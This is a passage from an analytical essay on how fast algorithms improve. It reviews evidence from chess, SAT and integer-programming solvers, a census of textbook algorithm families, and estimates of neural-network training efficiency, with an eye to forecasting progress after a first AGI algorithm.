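Overall, she found that gains from algorithms were about 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that progress tended to be incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated both findings, the first with low confidence, and noted that nobody had updated the figures since 2013.

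Grace warned about selection bias, since the best-known problems may be the ones that improve fastest (or slowest), and advised readers to consider the motives of whoever reports a speedup. She trusted competitions more than retrospective analyses, and problems singled out early more than problems chosen after they had improved. She thought Grötschel's example had very likely been chosen to show a large speedup. Competitions can still be biased, because qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when developers target the measure.

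Chess has one of the longest records. Programs are given Elo ratings based on their results, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. The best programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Grace attributed roughly half of this to hardware, though her estimates were very noisy. To confirm that software had contributed, she compared two versions of the program Rybka on equivalent hardware. Version 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2,892 and version 4.1 was rated 3,102, so the newer version should score about 77% against the older.

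Chess progress was much less smooth in the last few years of the data than in the first forty. Nearly all the progress after 2006 came in one jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka took the lead. The jump looked larger on one Swedish rating list than elsewhere because its maintainers switched to a faster computer at the same time. Houdini, the top program in 2013, owed much of its strength to ideas from open-source programs, according to its author. If sharing ideas speeds up progress, there should have been a burst of improvement once good open-source programs appeared, but Grace found no recent one in the ratings.

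In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones measures the gap in skill between the two players. Programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less steady in a yearly contest against strong teenage players, where the winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year but did not change for three years at another point. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best professionals in 2016, sooner than extrapolating from one stone a year would suggest, although its makers also used a great deal of hardware.

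### Why integer programming looks both fast and smooth

The fastest progress in Grace's report was in mixed integer programming, which is linear programming where some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of vans a bakery buys. This condition makes the problem much harder, because the solver has to search through many combinations. Grace had data from tests of CPLEX, a commercial solver, in which versions from 1991 to 2007 were run on 1,852 problems from real applications. Its speed roughly doubled each year, although some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

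*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes a test by Lodi, who ran the first and last versions from a 16-year series of solver releases on 1,734 problems. The last version was 68 times faster on average, which is one doubling every 2.6 years. Yearly doubling would have made it 65,000 times faster, and Grötschel gave a similar figure of about 30,000 for 1991 to 2008.

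Much of this difference probably comes from how unsolved problems are counted. The 1991 version could solve only 15% of the problems within about eight hours, while the 2007 version could solve 67%. A problem the old version failed to solve might have taken it a century, so counting it as eight hours understates the speedup. Comparing neighboring versions avoids some of this error, because they can solve more of the same problems. Multiplying the gains from those comparisons gives a much larger total speedup, but that total no longer describes any one set of problems.

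The curve is smooth partly because of averaging, as with prices for whole industries. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a 21-year record of CPLEX and a later solver, Gurobi, and notes that the measure combines many problems of varying difficulty. Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and did the analysis, so he had a reason to show large gains. However, the time limit understated the gains by making the older solvers look better than they were.

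### SAT competitions and retrospective records

SAT is the best domain for comparing competitions with records compiled afterwards. The task is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be set so that a set of conditions all hold. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, for example. Competitions have run every year or two since 2002, and Grace analyzed those of 2007, 2009 and 2011.

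She used 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that had appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one program had solved. The best time fell by an average of 35% from one competition to the next, or 19% a year. For random problems, which the organizers replaced each time, it fell by 12% a year in the easier part of the distribution and 29% a year in the harder part. These figures from her tables are somewhat higher than the 5–15% in her summary. At 19% a year, halving the time takes over three years.

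Times for some problems hardly changed, while others fell to a small fraction of what they had been. Harder problems improved faster, with times improving by 9% a year for problems that first took less than a second and by 24% for those that first took more than 100 seconds. Grace's averages probably understate progress a little. She gave extra weight to problems with short times in the first competition, and some of those times were short by luck, which made later results look worse.

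The retrospective record comes from João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who chose his problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One of them, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. This is a 180,000-fold speedup in seven years, or one doubling about every five months, but 80% of the doublings came in the first two years. Another problem, c6288, remained unsolved throughout, even though the selection favored progress.

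The histories contrast with the competitions partly because of selection, but also because the two records cover different years. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports that researchers speak of a revolution in the late 1990s, when solvers began to learn from dead ends. An older solver tries values for the variables and backs up when it reaches a dead end. The newer kind also identifies the cause and adds a condition that rules it out, which avoids a whole group of similar dead ends. Grasp, a 1996 solver, already did this. In a second table by Marques-Silva, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds for bf1355-638 and Grasp took 0.02, a difference far too large for two years of better hardware to explain.

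The second table continues until 2008, and its later years look much more like the competitions. Two of the hardest problems that anyone could solve in 2003 took about 27% less time in 2008, or 6% less per year, while some easier ones took longer than before. Marques-Silva's record therefore shows very rapid progress around one major insight and slow progress afterwards, on problems that the same person chose for the same purpose. Grace's competition data begin about a decade after Grasp, so they leave out all of the rapid progress.

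Competitions are biased in the opposite direction from history books. People organize a competition once a field has several working programs and an agreed way to compare them, and by then the largest early gains may be over. A forecast for the first AGI algorithm concerns the period just after an algorithm begins to work, which a competition is likely to miss.

The first versions of ordinary programs can often be made much faster too. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a translation program in a widely used library that checked each of 900 million pairs of words against every sentence in its collection. Most pairs never occur together, so the programmer reordered the loops to look only at pairs that did. In a collection of 100,000 sentences, this cut the work from 90 trillion steps to 10 million. The change required no new theory and would not appear in a history of algorithms.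 The essay's examples are also a selected sample, because people rarely write about code that was already fast. Still, they show that a large early speedup does not require a deep insight.

### Old programs on new machines

Grace suggested running historical programs on modern hardware to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of hardware. Koch and colleagues did this for linear and integer programming. They ran the best commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on a modern computer, and compared the fastest solver from each group on each problem. To estimate the effect of hardware, they ran old software on a Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times faster.

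| | Speedup from algorithms, about 2001–2020 | Average time to double | Share of hardware's doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9 times | 6.3 years | 73% |
| Mixed integer programming | 50 times | 3.5 years | 131% |

The averages are consistent with Grace's conclusion that algorithms matter about as much as hardware, but they are far below one doubling a year. Algorithms gave a 43,000-fold speedup over fifteen years in Grötschel's example, compared with a ninefold speedup for linear programming over a later twenty-year period. Progress probably did slow between the two periods, since an earlier study that Koch and colleagues mention also found about a thousandfold gain from linear-programming algorithms between 1987 and 2001. Grötschel's choice of model may also explain part of the difference.

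Both averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish within 24 hours. In the newest collection of integer problems, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues consider this the greatest progress in the period, but a speedup factor has no natural way to include it. They calculated the factor in two ways, using the same solvers and problems. With a limit of one hour per problem, and unsolved problems counted as taking an hour, the new solvers were 37 times faster. With a limit of 24 hours, and each failure counted as a hundred times the limit, they were 8,125 times faster.

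In their experience, when a hard problem goes from unsolvable to solved, the reason is almost always better algorithms. After that, better algorithms and faster computers both tend to shorten the solving time, until the problem counts as easy and only better hardware helps. One linear program became public in January 2008, when no software could solve it. A researcher solved it in April 2009 with a run of 139 days, and about ten years later it took 16.5 hours on a much larger machine. The later improvement is a factor of 200, but the earlier one, from unsolvable to solved in 139 days, can't be expressed as a finite factor.

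Most of the gains in integer programming came from many moderate ideas, including new ways to find good solutions early, detect symmetry and rule out useless branches of the search. One method often makes another more effective, since removing some variables can allow the other to remove more. Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns because each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. Theoretical progress in linear programming was quite limited, and many of its gains came from preparing the problem better and handling tables of mostly zeros faster. This work is hard to classify as insight or experience, because each trick is an idea that one can state, but developers learn which tricks are worth having by testing them on thousands of problems.

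Fichte and colleagues ran three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, each | 37 to 73 solved | 71 to 93 solved |
| Old solvers, at least one of three | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, each | 77 to 106 solved | 188 to 195 solved |
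| New solvers, at least one of three | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of hardware progress alone raised the combined score from 87 to 124, as did twenty years of algorithmic progress alone. Together they raised it to 198, much more than the two separate gains would suggest, possibly because people design software for the machines they have. The newest solver was the best on the 2019 computer but the weakest of its team on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspected that tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible. There may therefore be no definite answer to what percentage of progress came from algorithms.

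If hardware and algorithms contributed equally, and the two computers differed in speed by about a factor of 20, as Koch and colleagues measured for a similar pair, better algorithms cut SAT solvers' running time by about 14% a year. This rough estimate lies within the range in Grace's summary, although it comes from different solvers and problems and a longer period. The problems were not a random sample, because the researchers rejected one set as too easy and others as too large for the old machine.

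The experiment also included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style and without hardware tricks, which helps isolate the effect of learning from dead ends. On the 2019 computer, his solver without learning solved 4 of the 200 problems and his solver with learning solved 98. Even on the 1999 computer, the solver with learning solved 31. But with Knuth's program for simplifying problems in advance added, the solver without learning solved 45 on the 2019 computer, more than the solver with learning did on the 1999 computer. Whether a major insight improves results more than twenty years of hardware progress can therefore depend on what else the program does.

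### The upper end of the record

Reviews of the published evidence tend to give faster rates than these tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that estimates of progress are often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, though some domains stagnate while others improve rapidly. Researchers mostly publish such estimates for fields that have seen progress, and this selection may also affect the estimates for language models.

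A selected sample can still be informative about the upper end of what happens. Grace herself argued that an optimistic sample can give a better picture of fast progress than a representative one, provided the reader remembers that it is optimistic. In the invented example, the book contains an average of 12.6 of the 14 huge improvers, which is nearly all of them. Someone who wants to know whether an algorithm can ever become 43,000 times faster in fifteen years needs only one genuine case. That may be the more useful thing to know when planning against dangerous outcomes.

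The upper end deserves more weight if the first AGI algorithm is likely to belong there. That algorithm would be extremely valuable, and linear programming, which had decades of commercial interest, improved quickly. It would also be new, and both Grasp and the 2008 linear program suggest that the largest gains come early. But Christiano argues that AGI would have slightly worse predecessors, which implies that people would already have made many of the early gains before a program counted as AGI.

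The extreme cases also tend to be single problems, such as one planning model or one SAT formula. An AGI algorithm has to perform nearly every cognitive task, so its overall improvement might look more like an average over thousands of problems, which would be smaller and smoother than the improvement in the extreme cases. But if all its tasks depend on the same few operations, making those operations a thousand times faster would speed up every task at once, and averaging would not smooth the jump.

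## A census of algorithm families

Histories and competitions cover only a handful of problems. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT, applies one rule to a much broader sample. They used course syllabuses from 20 leading universities to pick 11 areas of computer science, then took one widely used textbook for each area and each decade since the 1960s. The total was 57 books because some areas had no textbooks in the early decades. A problem entered the sample if a book's authors thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper dealt with it.

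An algorithm family is the set of all algorithms that solve a given problem. Sherry and Thompson traced the histories of the 113 families in the sample through 1,137 research papers. Algorithm Wiki's *Algorithm Families*, a list from the project's public database, includes problems as varied as sorting, linear programming, matrix multiplication, line drawing, secret sharing and the puzzle of placing n queens on a chessboard.

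### Worst-case time complexity

Sherry and Thompson compared such different problems by their algorithms' worst-case time complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the input size n, for the hardest input of each size, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. For example, a simple method might need 0.5(n² + n) steps to put n filenames in alphabetical order, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 files. Its complexity is n² because doubling a large n roughly quadruples the number of steps, whatever the constant factor.

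Complexities such as n, n log n, n² and n³ are called polynomial because the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With exponential complexity, such as 2ⁿ, the work grows far faster because every extra item multiplies it. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares this to guessing the combination of a lock with ten digits on each dial. Four dials allow 10,000 combinations, few enough to try one by one, but fifty dials allow 10⁵⁰.

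In the census, an algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers its family's worst-case complexity. Making the same method run twice as fast, using less memory, or splitting the work across many machines doesn't count. The rule therefore excludes the one step that the maker of the matrix-multiplication video defended as practical.

### From a complexity class to a yearly rate

If an old algorithm needs A(n) steps and a new one needs B(n), the gain is A(n)/B(n). Spread over t years, it gives a yearly rate of

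(A(n)/B(n))^(1/t) − 1

Sorting is one algorithm family. Insertion sort puts each item in its place among those already sorted, and its complexity is n² for a list of n items. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half, then merges the sorted pieces. It takes about log₂ n rounds of merging with about n steps each, so its complexity is n log n. Suppose it took fifty years to get from insertion sort to merge sort.

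| n | n² | n log₂ n | Gain | Yearly rate over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | 100 times | 9.7% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | 50,000 times | 24% |

Both rates describe the same discovery. Nobody can say how fast sorting improved without first choosing how much there is to sort.

Real programs show the same pattern with smaller gains. *An Empirical Comparison of Sorting Algorithms* (ChalmersGU Data Structure Courses) reports that insertion sort took 0.88 seconds to sort 10,000 items and merge sort took 0.009, a gain of about 98 times. For 100,000 items, the times were 82 and 0.105 seconds, a gain of about 780 times. The formula predicts gains of about 750 and 6,000, so it overestimates both by a factor of nearly eight, but it correctly predicts that the gain grows eightfold between the two sizes.

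It is unclear what n would be for an AGI algorithm. It could be the number of facts that bear on a decision, perhaps a few thousand, or the number of words in a training collection, which could be trillions. The answer greatly affects any rate taken from the census.

### Results for the 113 families

Sherry and Thompson could calculate improvement rates for 110 of the families. They compared these rates with how fast computer chips improved on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

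| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Time for the median family to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | under 3 years |

The median family improved faster than hardware only at an input size of about a trillion. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. A forecaster who knows only that something is an algorithm should therefore be very unsure how fast it will improve.

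The yearly rates for the fastest families have little meaning, because they come mostly from replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one, and the gain then depends heavily on the problem size. If a method goes from 2ⁿ steps to n³ over fifty years, the gain at n = 1,000 is about 10²⁹², or almost 700,000-fold every year. But nobody ever ran the old method at that size, because no computer could have finished. At n = 20, where the old method was usable, the same change gives a gain of 131 times, or 10% a year. It is still fair to call these families "transformed", since problems that had been out of reach became routine.

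The median is fragile for a different reason. Nearly half of the families are close to zero, so the median family is one of the slowest among those that made real progress. If 50 of the 110 families had no progress, adding eleven neglected problems that also had none would bring the median to zero. Textbooks probably leave out many neglected problems, so the median for all algorithms could easily be much lower than 15%.

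The result depends less on how one draws the boundaries between families. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson used 128 families instead of 113 and measured the size of a matrix by its side rather than by its number of entries. They got the same three medians and found 13% of families in the fastest group.

### Large steps in slow families

The average family has eight algorithms, but only 1.44 of those after the first lowered the family's complexity. For a fifty-year-old family, that is about one improvement every 35 years. Algorithms improved in large but infrequent steps, which Sherry and Thompson contrast with the smooth improvement of hardware.

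The family of algorithms for the maximum subarray problem shows what the steps look like. The problem is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of numbers, such as a shop's monthly profits and losses. In the list −2, 5, −1, 4, −7, 3, that stretch is 5, −1, 4, which sums to 8. Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)* gives dates for the main methods.

| Year | Method | Complexity | Gain over the previous method at n = 1 million |
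|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Add up every stretch separately | n³ | – |
| 1977 | Get each sum from the previous one by adding a single number | n² | 1 million times |
| 1978 | Split the list in half and combine the answers | n log n | 50,000 times |
| 1982 | Go through the list once | n | 20 times |

The last method, Kadane's algorithm, keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. The answer is the largest total it reaches. Each step in the table is an insight in the strict sense, since a person can state it in a sentence and check it by hand. Progress was also lumpy, because the largest step supplied half of the 40 doublings. The dates are less certain than the table suggests. *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Sub-Array Problem* (2023) begins its history in the late 1970s, so the final idea may be older than listed.

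A yearly average describes such a path badly. The trillionfold gain averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019. Someone who applied that rate throughout would predict only a 27-fold gain in the first five years, when the whole trillionfold gain occurred, and rapid progress after 1982, when there was none.

Most families in the census had fewer large steps that came from ideas than this one, or none. Fast progress needs many such steps or a few enormous ones, and most families had neither, so the typical family improved slowly.

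The census somewhat exaggerates how lumpy progress is, because it counts an improvement only if it changes an algorithm's complexity. A hundred small refinements that together make a program fifty times faster are not counted. Many of the gains that Koch and colleagues found in linear and integer programming came from such refinements. Counting only changes in complexity also nearly guarantees that the recorded improvements come from insight, because tuning a program rarely changes how its work grows with n.

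### The first years of a family

Since the first AGI algorithm would be new, the most useful figure would be how fast algorithm families improve at each age. Neither the paper nor the Algorithm Wiki gives this figure. The wiki dates individual algorithms, so someone could calculate it. But the later studies listed in Algorithm Wiki's *Research* cover lower bounds, memory, parallel computing, approximation, data structures and the countries discoveries came from, and none groups improvements by age.

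The first algorithm in a family was usually crude. According to Sherry and Thompson, 31% of families began with an exponential algorithm, another 50% with a polynomial one of n² or worse, and only 19% with one of n log n or better. Many first algorithms used brute force, meaning that they tried every possibility.

The closest available figures for the time until a family's first improvement are average yearly chances of moving between complexity classes. A family at n³ had a 1.55% chance of moving to n² in any given year, or about one in seven over a decade. The yearly chance of moving from n² to n was 0.5%. These averages combine new and old families, so they would not reveal an early burst of progress.

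Some individual families improved almost at once. The maximum subarray problem went from n³ to n log n within about a year. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a cubic method for arranging a search tree so that common entries are quick to find, where the naive approach takes exponential time. T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published an n log n method the same year. But Sherry and Thompson picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases provide little evidence about the typical delay.

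The date of the first algorithm is also a strange starting point for measuring improvement. Anyone who can state a problem can usually state the brute-force method too, so a short gap before the next method may only show that nobody took the first one seriously. The first algorithm's complexity can also be uncertain. In Algorithm Wiki's *Delaunay Triangulation (Delaunay Triangulation)*, about a way of joining points into triangles, the entry for the naive method of 1934 lists n⁴ with a question mark and gives n² as the earlier value. The best method listed takes n log n, so for 1,000 points the total gain is a factor of either about a hundred or about a hundred million.

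Unlike most first entries in the census, the first AGI algorithm would have to be fast enough to use. A brute-force method that would take billions of years to finish would not count as general intelligence, even if it would eventually give the right answers. The largest gains in the census, from exponential to polynomial, would therefore mostly come before the first AGI algorithm existed. But if the first AGI could handle a wide range of short tasks and the computation it needed grew exponentially with task length, a polynomial replacement would transform it, much as it transformed those 14% of families.

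### The slowdown after the 1970s

In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known. The share of known families improved had fallen to 7% by the 2010s, according to Liu's *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021).

Liu looked for an explanation in lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm for a problem can do better than a certain complexity. Sorting has a simple lower bound. Three items can be in six orders. Each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and sorting three items can require at least three comparisons. By the same reasoning, sorting n items can require at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows as n log n. Merge sort achieves this growth rate, so no method based on comparisons can improve on its complexity.

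Liu found that 64% of the families had reached their lower bound and another 15% were close to it. Sequence alignment, which counts the edits needed to turn one string of letters into another, has had an n² algorithm since 1968. In 2015, two teams showed that this was the best possible, assuming a widely believed conjecture, so the lack of progress since 1968 isn't evidence of how good researchers were at finding new ideas.

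Some of Liu's optimal families are optimal only in a weak sense. For problems that appear to need exponential time, she counted any exponential algorithm as optimal, although one such algorithm can be far faster than another. A later study from the same research group puts the share of optimal families at around half.

Part of the slowdown therefore comes from algorithm families reaching their limits. This need not apply to a new AGI algorithm, which could start far from any limit. Ideas may also have become harder to find, which would matter more for AGI. Perhaps families also improve most when they are young, and many were young in the 1970s. That would explain some of the slowdown and help a lot in predicting how a first AGI algorithm would improve, but the published figures can't separate the effect of age from that of the decade.

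### Memory

Algorithms can improve in memory use as well as running time. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the working memory required by more than 800 algorithms, using a slightly expanded list of 118 families. Nearly 80% of the families had never had an improvement in how memory use grows with n.

Many algorithm families had little room to reduce memory use, since in 84% of families the best algorithm needs working memory at most proportional to the input. Researchers also paid less attention to memory, and only 14% of papers that introduced an algorithm analyzed its memory use. In the 20% of families where memory use did improve, it fell faster than the time to access memory chips, which improved by about 3% a year.

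Progress on time and memory can also conflict. In 17% of families, no single algorithm is best at both, and that share has been growing. An AGI algorithm that becomes a thousand times faster could still be expensive to run if it needs as much memory as before.

### Approximate answers

The algorithms covered so far are exact, which means they always give the right answer. A learning system's answers are usually only approximately right, so approximation algorithms might seem a better guide to AGI. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) collects 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems and compares the best of them with the best exact ones.

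For some problems, accepting an approximate answer saves an enormous amount of computation. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, and the best exact methods take exponential time. If a trip up to 1.5 times the shortest is good enough, a cubic-time method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that seem to need exponential time for an exact answer have a polynomial-time approximation.

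But only about 20% of problems have benefited, and 85–90% show no noticeable speedup at any of the sizes and error levels that Li and colleagues tried. Allowing larger errors hardly changed this. The gains were either negligible or enormous, with very few in between. For some problems, such as those with yes-or-no answers, it is difficult to define a nearly right answer.

Progress on approximation algorithms also did not slow down the way progress on exact algorithms did. In every decade since the 1970s, 8–12% of the problems gained from approximation. Some of the apparent slowdown in algorithms may therefore come from a change in what researchers worked on.

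A neural network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations, so it can only approximate the answers to problems that need more. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems allow fast approximations with a guarantee, many functions that networks learn will also lack guarantees.

That is a good argument about reliability but a weaker one about usefulness, because a guarantee covers even the hardest possible input, while a person or a learning system mostly needs to do well on inputs that occur in practice. A delivery company, for example, doesn't care if its route planner fails on a very hard map that its drivers will never use.

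A learning system still resembles the approximate case more than the exact one, because it can trade accuracy for speed and a slightly worse answer often has nearly the same value. But the largest jump for the traveling salesman problem came from giving up exactness, which an AGI built on learning would have done from the start, so the resemblance doesn't imply that the first AGI algorithm would gain as much. The later history of approximate methods is the closer match. For the version of the traveling salesman problem where the stops are points on a map, that history consists of several smaller jumps within polynomial time.

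### Bias from textbooks and worst cases

The census has much less of the selection bias found in histories of celebrated algorithms, because it includes dozens of problems on which nobody made progress. Using older textbooks also helps, because an author in the 1960s could not have chosen problems based on progress made in the 1980s. But Liu points out that textbook problems are likely to be unusually well studied. Their algorithms have probably improved more so far than those for other problems, and may have less room left to improve.

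Sherry and Thompson also left out tasks without a precise right answer, such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph. Much of what people would want from an AGI is of this kind, so the sample may be least representative of the work that matters most here.

Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and found that including constant factors barely changed the total gain. Constants may matter more in the remaining families, because complicated algorithms are more likely to have large constants and their steps are harder to count. The best-known examples are the successors of Strassen's method, whose large constants make them impractical.

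The reliance on worst cases is a more serious problem. In the sorting test from the Chalmers and Gothenburg course, insertion sort took 175 seconds for 100,000 items in reverse order but only 0.003 seconds for a list already in order. On the sorted list, it was 28 times faster than merge sort, which the census ranks far above it.

A census based on worst cases can even miss very large practical improvements. Learning from dead ends made SAT solvers dramatically better in the late 1990s but left their worst case exponential. The census counts a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement, because in theory both are hopeless for large inputs. Researchers found the shortest trip through one set of 85,900 stops, using 136 years of processor time and an analysis specific to that case, although exact methods for the traveling salesman problem are in theory often hopeless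 at as few as 100 stops. If the first AGI algorithm improves mainly on the inputs it receives in practice, it could improve much faster than the median family and still show no improvement in a census of this kind.

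## Trends in the efficiency of neural-network training

Surveys of algorithms' worst-case running times cannot include neural networks, because nobody can prove how many steps a network needs to learn a task. Researchers instead measure progress by experiment. They choose a level of performance, such as labelling a certain share of photographs correctly, and compare the compute (number of arithmetic operations) needed to train a network to that level in different years. If a network from 2019 needs a tenth of the compute that one from 2012 needed, training efficiency has improved tenfold.

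Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance avoids a problem with comparing accuracies. Rises from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99% are both gains of five percentage points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes nearly all of them. Compute has the same unit for every task and every level of performance.

Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a system, but the first AGI algorithm could also need too much compute to run. Training and running compute have sometimes fallen together. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that the compute needed to label one photograph as well as AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 18-fold in five years, about as fast as the compute needed for training.

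### Early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained networks newer than AlexNet from public code and measured how much compute each one used to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

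Small choices affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer networks' learning-rate schedules, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found faster progress on other tasks than on image classification. The compute needed to match an early translation system fell 61-fold in three years. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota two months after the original, with a fifth of the compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero, about a year after its predecessor, needed an eighth of the compute to play Go equally well. These last two cases resemble what would follow a first AGI algorithm, when the team that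 built it would soon try to build it again with less compute. But two successes are weak evidence about how often such attempts succeed.

Measured progress also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that progress looks small when the target is easy, because the old network could have reached it with slightly more compute, and enormous when the target is hard, because the old network might have needed vastly more. They estimated that the choice of target could change the measured pace by about a factor of ten.

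Researchers fitted a formula to published image-recognition models at many levels of accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did the same for 231 language models. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every h months, a year of progress reduces it by a factor of 2^(12/h).

| Source | Task | Compute halved every | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Images at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
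| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Even the slowest of the three central estimates is far faster than the 15% a year at which the median algorithm family improved for an input size of one million. The estimates also differ widely from each other. Over five years, the compute requirement falls about 13-fold if it halves every 16 months and about 180-fold if it halves every 8 months.

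### How a regression separates better methods from larger runs

Newer models do better partly because researchers have better methods and partly because they train with more compute. A regression can separate the two by comparing many models at once. A simplified version is

ln L = a − b ln C − ct

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), C is the training compute and t is the number of years since the start of the data. Models from the same year with different amounts of compute show how much compute helps, which gives b. Models from different years with similar compute show how much the methods have improved, which gives c. In practice, a computer finds the values of a, b and c that fit all the models best.

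To convert years into compute, note that a year of better methods lowers ln L by c. Raising ln C by c/b, which means multiplying compute by e^(c/b), would lower ln L by the same amount. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore halves every (b/c) ln 2 years.

Suppose better methods lower the loss by 5% a year. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, a year of better methods has about the same effect as tripling compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 5%, the same year has the effect of a tenfold increase. A modest error in estimating how much compute lowers the loss can therefore greatly change the estimated rate of improvement in methods, when that rate is measured in equivalent compute.

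*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a more detailed formula, equivalent to

L = E + A/(N·e^(pt))^α + B/(D·e^(qt))^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A, B, α and β are constants. After t years, better methods make the network perform as if it were e^(pt) times larger and had been trained on e^(qt) times as much text. Since training takes about 6ND operations, effective compute grows at the rate p + q, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

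The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in those models. Versions in which α and β change over time did almost as well, so the benefit of better methods could still depend on the size of the training run. It is also hard to tell b from c, because compute and publication date rose together. The most helpful comparison would be a huge network trained in 2012, but nobody trained one.

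### Estimates since 2025

One way to reduce this problem is to estimate the effect of compute only among models made in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with Meta's LLaMA models, which come in families of different sizes that share a training recipe. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score S. They then assumed

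S = k ln C + m

where k is the benefit of more compute and m is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within each family, used it to calculate m for every model, and measured how fast m rose among the most capable ones. On average k was 0.168 and m rose by 0.297 a year, so a year was worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly factor (95% interval) |
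|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) |

Each family contributed only four models. The team distrusted the low value for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it, so the overall range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

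*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its regression includes a separate term for each major developer, so one company's advantage over its rivals isn't counted as progress by the whole field. Between the first and last parts of the period, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the yearly factor is about 3.4. Among the 122 models from major developers, however, the paper's coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2 times over the same 20 months, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

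In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reviewed estimates of how quickly efficiency improves in the first and largest stage of training. Including their error ranges, the estimates ran from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. The reviewer's best guess for all stages together was a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The reviewer warned that this guess might be different on another day.

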